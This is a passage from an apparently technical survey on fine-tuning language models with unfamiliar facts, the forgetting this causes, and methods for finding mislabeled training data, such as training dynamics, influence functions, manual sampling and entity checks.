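Training on a correct fact can still do harm if the fact is new to the model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned language models on 8,000 questions they could already answer and 8,000 they could not, with answers taken from relations recorded in Wikipedia. To measure whether the models forgot what they knew, the researchers tested them on a separate set of familiar questions that were not used in training.

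As a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters learned the question format, its accuracy on the separate set rose to 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unfamiliar facts. The table shows final accuracy (%) when training changed different parts of the model. Attention layers pass information between positions in the text, while feed-forward layers process each position separately.

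| Training | Unfamiliar facts | Familiar facts in training | Familiar facts kept separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar facts only, all layers | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |
| Both kinds, all layers | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| Both kinds, feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Both kinds, attention layers only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |

How to treat an unfamiliar fact therefore depends on the purpose of training. If the aim is to teach a format or style, it is better for the model not to learn the fact, which is the reasoning behind SEAL. But training only the attention layers has much the same effect without having to decide which facts are unfamiliar.

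When the aim is to teach new facts, an abstention loss slows that learning. Kaplan and colleagues instead penalize the model when its predictions drift from those of an earlier copy trained for one epoch on familiar facts. This cut forgetting from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as without the penalty. The penalty also helped when the model trained on 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, where accuracy on familiar facts fell 1.7 points from its peak, compared with 7.4 under standard training. The penalty protects what the model knows but doesn't check whether a new fact is true.

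Forgetting also depended on what the new facts were about. Invented names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena" for a city, caused more forgetting as their number grew, while random strings of characters caused almost none, even with a million new facts. Both kinds of name were new to the model, so unfamiliarity alone does not determine how much forgetting a fact causes.

Unfamiliar facts can be hard to teach even without abstention. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuned models answered up to 80% of questions that resembled their training data, but none about newly introduced entities with uncommon names. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that models learned about new people slowly and forgot old facts quickly, and that mixing old facts into the training data only partly prevented the forgetting. Reducing the weight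 of unfamiliar labels would presumably slow learning further.

### Using the course of training

The way a prediction changes during training can separate hard examples from mislabeled ones better than the loss at a single point in training. For a difficult photograph of a dog, the probability of "dog" may stay low but rise faster than that of any other class. For a photograph of a cat labeled "dog", the probability of "cat" rises faster at first. Pan and colleagues keep an example if the probability of its given label rises faster than that of every other class, even when its loss is high. Adding this rule to the loss-based method raised the share of correct CIFAR-100 labels it kept from 69% to 82%. With human annotators' real errors, test accuracy rose from 60.2% to 62.7%.

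An older measure, from *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020), is the gap between the given label's score and the highest other score, averaged over training. *LiLAW* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.97 for this measure after three epochs on CIFAR-100 with half the labels randomly wrong. But random errors are the easiest to find, and an error that the network learns immediately looks correct by all these measures.

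To catch such errors, Yuan and colleagues (2025) recheck the early-learned examples with the network from a later epoch. They remove those where the later network confidently predicts another class and small changes to the image hardly affect the loss. In one test on CIFAR-10 with image-dependent noise, this step removed 300 more images, 91% of them mislabelled, but the share of wrong labels among the selected images fell only from 12.5% to 12.1%.

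The full method, repeated over several rounds, did much better. On CIFAR-100 with labeling errors made by human annotators, it reached 66.5% accuracy, against 54.5% for ordinary training and 58.6% for the best competing method. Yuan and colleagues warn that it may remove correctly labeled examples of rare classes when the classes are very unequal in size. They tested it only on images.

### Checking against something other than the loss

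Checking a small random sample of labels by hand can reveal errors whether their loss is high or low. Such a sample of 380 CIFAR-10 images would include about ten aeroplanes on the ground labelled "automobile", enough for someone to notice the pattern. An error that affects one label in a thousand would be missing from about two in three samples of this size.

Trusted labels can also help trace a mistake to the training examples behind it. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) estimates which training examples pushed the model towards a wrong answer on a given test image. For a misclassified MNIST digit, all ten of the most harmful examples had flipped labels. For a chest X-ray, only three of the ten did, with 20% of the training labels flipped. The paper calls this significant, but ten randomly chosen training examples would include at least three flipped labels about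 a third of the time.

For text, the natural check is to compare the reference with its source, which works whether the loss is high or low. However, filtering this way can remove a lot of data. When Flores and Cohan deleted every Cochrane reference with an unsupported name, number, date or condition, only 245 of 3,568 training examples remained. The share of outputs with an unsupported detail of this kind fell from 69.3% to 37.1%. Their check looks for matching entities, so it cannot detect contradictions, and it would reject the correct "150" in the librarian example. They tried GPT-4 as a more flexible checker, but it sometimes missed unsupported information, including the Cochrane dates, though newer models may well do better.

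Restricting abstention to entities protects correct but unusual wording. It doesn't protect calculated numbers or unfamiliar names, because both are entities. Even with this restriction, Cao and colleagues' model abstained on about 15% of true entities.

When the examples a model abstains on share a visible feature, as the monkey images did, a person can inspect them and decide whether the labels are wrong or the group is just difficult. This works only for labels with a high enough loss, so it might miss the aeroplanes labelled "automobile". Bai and colleagues found these by grouping the images within each class according to the network's internal features after long training. The grounded aeroplanes formed a separate cluster among the automobiles. Unusual automobiles with correct labels could also form a cluster, so a person still has to check the images.
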